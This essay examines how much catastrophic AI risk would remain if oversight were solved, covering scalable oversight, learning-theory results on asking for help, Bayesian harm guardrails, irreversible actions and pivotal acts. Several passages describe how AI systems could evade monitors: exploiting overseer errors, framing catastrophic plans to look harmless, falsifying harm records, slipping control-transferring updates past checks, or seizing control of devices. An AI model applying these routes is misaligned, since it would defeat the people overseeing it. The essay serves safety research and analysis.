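# Catastrophic Risk from Decisive AI Actions: What Would Remain if Oversight Were Solved

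## What oversight of AI actions is and what solving it would mean

Oversight of an AI system means judging the actions it proposes or has already taken, and blocking, correcting or penalising the bad ones. The overseer who judges them may be a person, a group, or people helped by other AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and AI companies build approval steps into products that act on a user's behalf.

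Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, who both work on AI safety, disagreed in a 2022 exchange about how much of the risk of an AI catastrophe would remain if people could judge every action of an AI system correctly. Such oversight might seem to remove the risk entirely, since a system that never gets a bad action past its overseer would have no way left to do harm. The answer depends a lot on what counts as an action, a correct verdict and a catastrophe.

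In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into monitoring and intervening. They point out that an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. People who have the responsibility without the control provide only an illusion of oversight. The thought experiment assumes that the overseer has the understanding, but gives it control only over actions that someone brings to it.

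Suppose an AI system proposes preventing epidemics by installing devices that clean indoor air in a billion buildings worldwide, and somebody has to approve or reject the plan. Nothing about the proposal is sinister, and if it works, respiratory epidemics will become rare. In scale it resembles what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action that decisively improves the long-run future, though it is much tamer.

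### What counts as an action

Sending the proposal is an action, and so is giving an order for forty thousand fans. The whole programme, with its ten years of contracts and software updates, is also an action in the sense that someone can approve or reject it. An overseer can judge actions correctly at one of these scales and still miss what matters at another.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it lost money because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. The sums were trivial, but no single erroneous output accounts for the failure. A reviewer who looked at one sale at a time might well have approved most of them, because shops do give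 discounts.

One response is to judge larger units. In Paul Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* (2016), an early attempt to state the problem formally, the judge looks at a transcript, the full record of what the system observed and did over one episode. When the judge can see that record depends on how long an episode is. If the whole air programme counts as one episode, the judge won't have the full record until the last device is on the wall.

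The alternative is to judge every command, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments and universities, people cannot approve each action once AI agents carry out long chains of them. The report recommends human decisions at set points, which operators should choose based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also cites warnings from Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation prompts start approving without looking.

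For the thought experiment, it makes sense to interpret "solved" generously. An action can be of any size, and a correct verdict on a small action takes account of the larger one it belongs to. For example, overseers would approve the order for forty thousand fans only if the whole programme should be approved.

### Before the action or after it

Most people picture oversight as approval beforehand, where the system proposes an action and goes ahead only if a person says yes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to require this approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond a limit the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks.

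With correction afterwards, the action goes ahead, the overseer looks at what happened, and then someone repairs the damage or changes the system. Gaube and colleagues contrast a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report on one patient with a designer who notices, over many patients, that the tool has drifted, and retrains it. Some developers want agents to come with an undo function. Google Cloud, for example, has called for grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit.

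Judging an action afterwards is easier in one respect, because the overseer can see the consequences. If a device irritates people's eyes in one hospital, someone complains, the hospital removes it and the designers learn from the problem. But judging afterwards only helps if it is still possible to correct the mistake. Removing a billion devices takes years, and it may never happen if the people who want them gone lose control of them in the meantime. So for the actions that matter most, a perfect overseer has to be right beforehand, when it has only a plan and some predictions to go on.

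### When the system knows more than its overseer

Checking a piece of work is fairly easy for someone who could have done it. For the air programme, almost nobody could have. An overseer would have to judge at least these things:

- **Design.** Do the devices clean the air in a damp classroom as well as they did in the test chamber?
- **Side effects.** What does thirty years of breathing treated air do to people? A fault that turns up in one building in a hundred thousand would turn up in ten thousand buildings.
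- **Suppliers.** Who makes the parts? Does every device depend on a component from one factory, and could someone there alter it without anybody noticing?
- **Control.** Once the devices are up, who can update their software or switch them off, and who gets that power if the company running the programme changes hands?

No one person has the expertise to check all of this. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this problem by dividing the checking among specialists. That helps, but specialists can miss problems that fall between their fields. For example, a toxicologist may approve the chemistry and a procurement lawyer may approve the contracts, but nobody may check whether the contracts let the supplier change the chemistry later.

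A knowledgeable system is harder to oversee because it also writes the case for its own plan. In *learning with catastrophes*, Christiano warned that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He proposed using a team of humans and AI systems as the judge, so that together they are more competent than the system they judge.

Scalable oversight aims to stay reliable when the overseen system knows more, or can do more, than the overseer. The term's usage varies a little. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace it from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, about using limited human supervision well in training, to a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

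The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges the arguments without having to work through the underlying task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theorem behind it: with optimal play, debate can answer any question in the class PSPACE while the judge does only a polynomial amount of work. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it goes far beyond what such a judge could settle alone. The theorem depends on optimal play, but real debaters make mistakes and real judges fall for bad arguments.

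Other methods train AI evaluators to take over parts of the human's judgement, or check a system's reasoning step by step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds the evidence for debate mostly theoretical. Checking steps has worked well in mathematics, where one can often tell whether a step is right, but this is seldom possible in open-ended work by agents, such as planning an air programme. In experiments where weaker language models judge stronger ones, oversight works in some conditions but, as *The Oversight Game* reports, fails when the gap in ability gets too large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of that gap. In those terms, solving oversight would mean that the chance of success stays at 100% however wide the gap becomes.

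Nobody is close to that. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses these protocols in production. Using AI overseers also raises the question of who checks them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists the unverified alignment of overseer systems as a core research gap, meaning that nobody has verified whether these systems pursue what their developers intend. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

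Bodkin and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that there may be too much AI work for humans to oversee before the work becomes too difficult for them to oversee. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of each company's new code. Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised and approved the result. The human can approve the result in this sense without understanding it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced.

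### Catastrophic actions

In the technical sense, a catastrophic action is one that is unacceptable even if it happens very rarely and the system behaves well the rest of the time. *Learning with catastrophes* gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian's death counts as a catastrophe in this sense because no number of safe journeys makes up for it, even though newspapers wouldn't use the word for a single road death.

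The definition comes from a difficulty in machine learning. Training usually improves average performance, which one failure in ten million decisions barely changes. Christiano therefore scores a system separately on its probability of ever failing catastrophically and on how well it performs otherwise.

He also says a judge should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle. A reader of the post noted that if the judge looked only at outcomes, an unlucky enough environment could produce a disaster whatever the system did, and then no system could pass. On this reading, a correct verdict depends on what a competent judge could have known about the action and does not require foresight of every accident.

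An action can be catastrophic in the everyday sense but not in the technical sense, or the reverse. Suppose a bad batch of air devices breaks down in ten thousand buildings. The press calls it a catastrophe, but the manufacturer replaces the batch and the programme carries on, so in the technical sense shipping it was an expensive mistake. A software update that permanently gives one party control of every device in the world is a catastrophic action in the technical sense, even if nobody gets hurt that day or notices the change.

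### How strong is "solved"?

People who say "suppose we solved oversight" can mean three quite different things.

The weakest sense in which oversight could be solved is that its verdicts are right on average. An overseer who is right 999 times in 1,000 would still make ten thousand errors in an air programme that involves ten million decisions. This reliability is enough if each error only sends a crate of fans to the wrong city. Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls such a setting low-stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much and retraining can fix errors in time. It is not enough if one of the errors is approving an update that hands over control of every device. The errors also might not be random, since a system that knows more than its overseer may be able to work out where the overseer goes wrong.

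A stronger claim is that the verdict is right on every action submitted, so every bad one is blocked, even if it is rare or cleverly presented. But this doesn't cover actions that are never submitted, such as those of a stolen copy of the system or a rival company's model. Even a willing developer may not have time to ask for a verdict. In *learning with catastrophes*, the judge is available throughout training but not once the system is at work, so even a perfect judge cannot stop a bad action at that point.

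In the strongest version of solved oversight, every AI system in the world submits its actions for checking and gets the right verdict on each. That would settle most of the question, leaving mainly arguments about what a right verdict is. It would also take far more than a research result, because every company, government and hobbyist with a capable model would have to accept the same checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without oversight, are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

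The argument usually assumes that the overseer correctly judges every action submitted to it, which is roughly what a complete technical success would deliver. "Solved oversight" refers to this assumption, made for the sake of argument, along with the condition that the judgments don't take too much time or money. That condition matters more than it may seem to, because people would soon stop consulting a perfect overseer that took a year to review each fan order.

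Residual risk is the catastrophic risk that would remain if oversight were solved. "Catastrophic risk" has its ordinary meaning here, the likelihood of a disaster from any cause. An overseer that blocked every catastrophic action submitted to it would remove one cause. A disaster could still come from a system whose owner never submitted its actions for review, or from the combined effect of many actions that were each acceptable when the overseer approved them.

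## What oversight can guarantee when errors are correctable and when they are not

An overseer who is sometimes late can still keep an AI system under control if every mistake is small and correctable. Most of the mathematics of machine learning assumes that mistakes are of this kind. When one decision can do irreversible harm, researchers can prove much less, and their proofs need stronger assumptions.

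### When retraining can fix mistakes

Christiano gave the low-stakes setting a formal definition in 2021. An AI system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] one at a time and answers them with outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Each output is a decision. The definition needs three more quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. An aligned system is one that does what people want.
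- ρ is a limit on how much one decision can matter. No two outputs at the same step may differ in U[t] by more than ρ.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers have time to train the system on everything up to step t before it makes its decision at step t + k.

The goal is for total utility to differ from what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). In the air programme, ρ might be the utility lost by sending one crate of fans to the wrong city, and k the number of orders that go out before a retrained system takes over.

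The argument that training can reach this goal starts by splitting the total loss into the losses from single decisions. Take k = 1, and let z[t] be the output of an aligned system at step t. If every decision were aligned, people would get U[1](z[1]). They actually get U[T](y[T]), because by the last step the real system has made all the decisions. The total loss is the difference between these two values.

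Suppose the real system makes the first decision and an aligned system makes the rest. Both U[1](y[1]) and U[2](z[2]) are the value of this course of events, so they are equal. The same holds at every step, so U[t+1](z[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]). If we add up the differences U[t](z[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all the steps, the intermediate terms cancel and only the total loss remains. For example, if aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100, and the real system's first three decisions reduce the value by 2, 0 and 1, the value falls to 98, stays there, and then falls to 97.

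So it's enough to keep the single-step losses small on average, as online learning does. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the system slightly after each example to reduce its error. If the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, the total shortfall against the best fixed system over T steps grows only in proportion to √T. The system may do badly for a while when new kinds of input arrive, but it adapts, and nobody has to anticipate the tricky cases.

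The argument becomes heuristic at its last step. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, so gradient descent may never find the best settings. Christiano replies that this handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, and that the fair comparison is with the best system training can find. The standard theorem also compares the learner with one fixed target, while his aligned system changes over time. Nobody can compute U[t] exactly, because some decisions depend on facts that won't come to light for years. He expects people to fill these gaps, and the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with his picture.

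Solved oversight would largely fill the last gap. The argument holds only if someone can tell good decisions from bad ones in time for retraining, which a perfect overseer can do.

If one decision can lose at most 1 unit (ρ = 1) and the retraining delay is ten decisions (k = 10), then, ignoring constants, the bound on the loss over 10,000 decisions is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, or 10% of the 10,000 at stake. Over a million decisions, the bound is 10,000 units, or 1% of the 1,000,000 at stake. This percentage keeps falling as the system makes more decisions.

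Now suppose one of the 10,000 decisions is whether to approve a software update that hands over control of every air device, and that this puts all 10,000 units at risk. Since ρ has to cover the worst decision, it rises to 10,000. The bound becomes 10,000 × 10 × 100, or ten million units. This is a thousand times the total that could be lost, so even a system that destroyed everything on its first day would satisfy the bound.

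That is why the low-stakes assumption rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. If a system can do either, retraining may come too late or not come at all. Such a system puts people in a high-stakes setting, where one decision, or a few, can do irreversible harm. (A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous, since harm can build up from many small decisions that nobody understands.)

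### How small risks add up

Suppose each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. The probability that a system makes a million such decisions without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%. To keep the total near 1%, the risk per decision has to be about one in a hundred million. For an air programme with ten million decisions, the risk per decision has to be about one in a billion.

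This works even if the risks aren't independent, as long as each figure is the risk at that step given that no catastrophe has happened yet.

Testing can't easily confirm that a risk is this low. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred million would therefore take around 300 million trials without a single failure. The trials would also have to resemble real decisions in every way except that failure does no harm.

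Small risks can add up even under a perfect overseer, because an overseer can be right to approve an action that carries a small risk, just as a surgeon can be right to operate. If the overseer correctly approves a million actions, each of which justifies a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe on its own, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 63%. An overseer judging the actions as a single programme would see this and reject it or ask for changes, but there is no such programme to judge when the actions come one by one from a million unconnected customers.

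### How often a system has to ask

An overseer who is always right could check every high-stakes decision beforehand, but that takes a lot of work, so it matters how often the system must consult the overseer.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical model of an agent whose errors may be irreparable. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ[t] is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

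Learning theory usually adds payoffs, so high ones can offset low ones. Plaut and colleagues multiply them instead. The product μ[1] × μ[2] × … × μ[T] is the probability of getting through all T steps without a disaster, and a single zero makes the product zero. The agent learns only from the mentor. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

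The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps minus the agent's own. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, regret is the agent's chance of causing one. As the number of steps T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help should go to zero.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to situations it hasn't asked about. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization, which means that if two situations are similar, then what the mentor would do in one is nearly as safe in the other. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. Then the assumption is

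|μ[t](x, m(x)) − μ[t](x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. The left-hand side is the extra risk of using advice about x′ when the situation is really x.

A perfect mentor and local generalization do not guarantee safety in general. Theorem 4.1 in the paper shows that worst-case expected regret goes to 1 for any agent whose share of questions goes to zero, so there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

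The proof splits the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, and only 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps, and it guesses wrong about half the time. The average wrong guess carries a risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

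The proof needs the number of sections to fall between the number of questions and the number of steps, where the damage is greatest. With no more sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would keep a fair chance of survival.

This construction works only if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern. Theorem 5.2 assumes instead that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any one place. Both dimensions are standard measures of how many different patterns a class can fit. Under either assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which regret and the share of questions both go to zero.

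The algorithm runs a version of Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. This limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, the agent also checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. This limits how bad each mistake can be.

How fast regret falls depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

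| Dimensions (n) | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

These numbers show only the trend, since the omitted logarithmic factor alone would multiply the regret column by about 14. A realistic description of a decision about factories, contracts and software would have far more than ten dimensions. So the theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and independent, but this may take a very long time.

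An agent that only avoids catastrophe might not be much use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No algorithm can do well on this problem without outside information.

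Some earlier work avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell then scores well, because no other policy would do better there. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who started from the same place and acted independently, so an agent in Hell falls further behind at every step. Its Theorem 10 shows that, under similar assumptions to before, both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, with an exponent of (2n+1)/(2n+2). With ten dimensions, making the run ten times longer lowers the average shortfall per step by only about 10%.

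Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a known class of policies that includes the mentor's, full observation of the situation, and a perfect measure of how far the current situation is from earlier ones. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent currently learns only by asking.

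These results mean that even a perfect overseer isn't enough if the system decides when to consult it. A system that asks about everything is as safe as the overseer. If it asks less often, its safety depends on whether it can recognize new situations and is willing to ask about them. The agent in these theorems asks because its algorithm requires it to, so the proofs don't cover a system that avoids asking.

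### Local generalization and new technology

Local generalization might not hold for a technology that nobody has used before. Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with a medical example. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 mm, the two spots wouldn't be similar, and a better description would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to have this description itself, only access to a correct measure of how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one.

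A lack of precedent is not a problem in itself. If the first air device is unlike anything the mentor has advised on, its distance from those earlier cases is large, so the agent asks the mentor. If oversight is solved, the agent then gets the right answer.

The agent may fail to ask for help when a situation differs from past ones in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose the mentor has approved 400 software updates for the air devices. Update 401 has the same size, format and supplier, but it also changes who can sign future updates. By most measures it is very close to the others, so the agent would install it without asking. A good description of the updates would place this one very far from the others, but someone has to know that signing rights matter. With a familiar technology, people have learned from past accidents which details to check. With an unprecedented one, they may learn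 this only from the first accident, which is too late if the accident is irreversible.

A large enough L always satisfies the assumption formally. If the risk goes from zero to certainty over a distance of 0.001, L has to be at least 1,000. But the bound on regret is proportional to L, so it becomes 1,000 times weaker than with L = 1. Dropping the assumption doesn't help either. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent can't make a single mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent that asks only rarely can meet this standard, even with a simple mentor and well-behaved inputs.

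So local generalization is reasonable for the hundredth version of something but doubtful for the first. Requiring a system to submit every action of certain kinds for review, such as anything that changes who controls the devices, is safer than letting it judge whether an action resembles earlier ones. People can list these kinds of action without knowing how the technology will fail, although they may miss some.

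### Calculating a limit on the harm

Another approach is to calculate how dangerous a proposed action could be and block it if the danger is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explore whether such a calculation can come with a guarantee. Their oracle keeps a large collection of theories about the world and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as data come in.

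They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' estimates of harm isn't safe, because the correct member may be in the minority. The true risk can't be higher than the most pessimistic estimate, but a large enough committee will always include someone who thinks that ordering fans is deadly. So the oracle has to exclude members whose theories the data have made implausible, while keeping the correct one.

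In the simplest case, where observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the oracle's probability for the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided it started above zero. Bengio and colleagues show that after enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the estimate of a "cautious but plausible" theory, the one whose probability multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts is highest. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

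Real agents change the world they observe, so their data aren't independent. The paper has a different bound for this case. The theories are ranked from most to least probable given the data, and a theory is kept if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Here δ is the chance of failure that people will accept, and P(i*) is the probability the oracle gave the true theory before seeing any data. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every step is no higher than the highest estimate among the remaining theories.

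This is a strong guarantee, because δ covers the whole run and doesn't grow with the number of decisions. But α may have to be very small. Suppose people accept a 1% chance that the bound fails, and the true theory started with a probability of one in a million. Then α has to be below one in a hundred million. The oracle has to consider theories that are almost certainly wrong, and any one of them can block an action. P(i*) also can't be looked up without knowing which theory is true. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't in the collection.

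The paper tests the idea on a toy problem. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps and earns rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

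Even under solved oversight, knowing the exact risk of every action isn't enough if the limit per action is too high for the number of actions. One experiment tested a guardrail that was given the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail would not have. With a strict enough limit, the agent almost never died. When the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, the agent died often. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each give about a 93% chance of death.

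Building a working guardrail from the theory raises several other problems. The calculation is far too large to do exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors. People also have to specify what counts as harm. And because the oracle learns about harm from records, it can't distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about recorded harm while the records are accurate. If the agent finds a way to falsify the records, the theory about recorded harm will predict them better. With a small enough α, the oracle keeps considering both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

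### Removing the option or delaying it

The discussion so far has been about how to judge an action. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that for some actions, judgement during operation comes too late, however good it is. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names.

In their model, monitors check an AI agent at regular intervals, and when they see signs of trouble they can slow it down, undo its work or stop it. Irreversible events, such as a wire transfer going out or a trade executing, can happen at any moment, at an average rate Λ. These events are instantaneous, so nobody can detect one and react before it is over. Over a period T, the probability of at least one such event is 1 − e^(−ΛT), no matter how many monitors there are, how often they check or how much power they have to intervene.

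If ΛT = 1, the formula gives a probability of 63%, the same as for a million decisions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. Lowering this probability requires reducing Λ before the system starts, by taking away its ability to perform the action. Removing 99% of the occasions for the action cuts the probability to about 1%. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading desks already do this by blocking oversized orders at the gateway instead of relying on someone to notice them afterwards.

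The conclusion follows very quickly from the assumptions, which deserve more scrutiny than the proof:

- The irreversible step is instantaneous.
- Nothing that people do while the system is running changes the rate at which such steps occur.
- An agent that has started to misbehave is not detectably more likely to take the step than one that hasn't.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that saying review can't catch the step is a substantive claim. The claim is fair for a payment that clears in milliseconds, but much less plausible for handing over a billion air devices, which would probably require months of contracts, test versions and negotiations about who holds the keys. Someone who noticed the preparations could stop them, which would lower the rate while the system was running.

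The argument also doesn't apply to an overseer who must approve an action before it can go ahead. Nagaraj and Lee count a design as prevention if it sends irreversible actions down a separate path that needs its own authorisation. Solved oversight with compulsory approval is prevention in this sense, but it is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces approval, because even a perfect overseer can only monitor a system that is able to act without approval.

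A built-in delay is a compromise between removing an action and allowing it freely. The step now takes time, so the first assumption no longer holds and monitors have a chance to react. For slower failures that people can reverse, Nagaraj and Lee derive the condition that detection and reaction together must take less time than the failure. The same condition should apply to an irreversible step with a waiting period. In their trading example, the monitors check ten times a second, and the formula gives an average of about 3.5 seconds to detect a problem, plus 0.05 seconds to react. They would be too slow to stop a payment that clears at once, but they could usually stop one that waits a minute.

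A delay helps only if the monitors can detect the problem. Nagaraj and Lee show that some kinds of misbehaviour leave no trace in what a given set of monitors observes, and in those cases waiting longer does not help. With a perfect overseer, the delay only has to be long enough for someone to refer the action to the overseer and for people to carry out the verdict.

The company in the air programme could build devices that accept no remote updates. Then no update could give anyone control of all the devices at once, but fixing a fault would mean sending technicians to a billion buildings. Or the company could delay every update by thirty days and let each building's owner refuse it. Remote repairs would still be possible, but urgent ones would be slow, so the company would want an exception for emergencies, and anyone trying to take over the devices would try to use that exception. If the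 company gets the design right, no single update can endanger the whole programme. This lowers ρ enough for ordinary correction to handle most of the mistakes that remain.

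## Pivotal acts and decisive strategic advantage

The air company can delay or give up its dangerous updates because it can clean the air without them. Some proposals don't leave that choice, because they are meant to be decisive and hard to undo. The best-known are what Yudkowsky calls pivotal acts.

### What counts as a pivotal act

In the Arbital article *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act can ensure that humanity gets a good future or greatly raise the chance of one.

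Until late 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, and the page's list of pivotal events included a hostile AI taking over the universe. This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so the difficulty of the easiest pivotal act depended heavily on whether ending the world counted. Most researchers already used "pivotal act" only for good actions, and in November 2021 a colleague rewrote the page to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement. The page now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for both kinds.

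"Pivotal action" here means an action or short series of actions, good or bad, that decisively changes who holds power. It helps to have one term for both kinds when discussing oversight, because an overseer looking at a plan has to work out whether it will save the world or ruin it. Defining the term by who holds power also lets people check within their own lifetimes whether an action was pivotal, which they couldn't do if the definition depended on effects a billion years away.

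Yudkowsky asks people not to stretch the term "pivotal act", because a loose definition wouldn't help funders choose between research projects. Suppose a funder who worries about human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher would rather write about self-driving lorries putting drivers out of work, because they know they can finish that paper. They argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are one of a great many things that affect growth, and growth is one of many that affect hostility. Almost any project could be linked to extinction risk by an argument this loose.

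He compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that destroys everything. Raising the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. With eight billion people alive, that one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so an action that is far from pivotal can still be among the best things anyone has ever done.

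A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year, but Yudkowsky lists it as not pivotal because AI would be just as dangerous afterwards. The air programme is not pivotal for the same reason.

A treaty to end a dangerous line of research is harder to classify. If countries can leave at six months' notice, or cheat without anyone noticing, the treaty only slows the research. Yudkowsky's nearest example is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and he calls it borderline. A temporary ban could still be enough if people had a good use for the time. If a plan for building safe AI needs six years, a treaty that reliably holds for six years is pivotal in combination with the plan.

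Uploading human researchers, meaning simulating their brains on a computer, does qualify as a pivotal act. In Yudkowsky's example, a limited AI system uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of their time takes less than four days. They might still fail to work out how to make advanced AI safe, but they could take their time checking their work instead of racing everyone else. The uploads also wouldn't exist without the AI system, whereas the lorry paper would be one small contribution among thousands.

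Whether disabling the world's AI hardware counts as a pivotal act depends on what people do afterwards. When someone suggested destroying every chip factory, Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same problem. He would count an action that destroyed the hardware and also kept anyone from replacing it until people chose to lift the ban. A commenter objected that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to prevent it, which the commenter thought sounded fairly pivotal. As with the treaty, that depends on how the researchers would use the ten years. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, written after the release of GPT-5, criticises the idea for concentrating on hardware and neglecting the people and power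 structures that would replace the hardware.

A hostile takeover is a pivotal action, since it decisively changes who holds power, but it isn't a pivotal act, because that term now covers only improvements. A group that took over the world with good intentions would presumably call its takeover a pivotal act, and an overseer who saw the plan beforehand would have to decide whether the group was right.

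### One actor or many

Anyone who disables all the world's AI hardware has to do it over its owners' objections. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that AI developers shouldn't plan such an act. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first group to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, should use it to forcibly shut down every other AGI project.

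Critch accepts their premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the developer has to act alone. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to have ways of shutting down AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to build them.

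His main objection concerns the years before the act. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions stop wanting to work with it, and its own staff start to suspect each other of disloyalty. People leave and talk, so rival developers hear about the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to build a powerful system first. Once the company has such a system, its staff feel they must use it before somebody stops them. So the plan can make a catastrophe more likely even if nobody carries it out.

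In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes an alternative that aims for the same result without relying on a single actor. His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a worldwide network of devices can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on everyone, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He expects a process to be safer because it can happen piece by piece, and more practical because nobody has to fear that one laboratory is about to change the world by force. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

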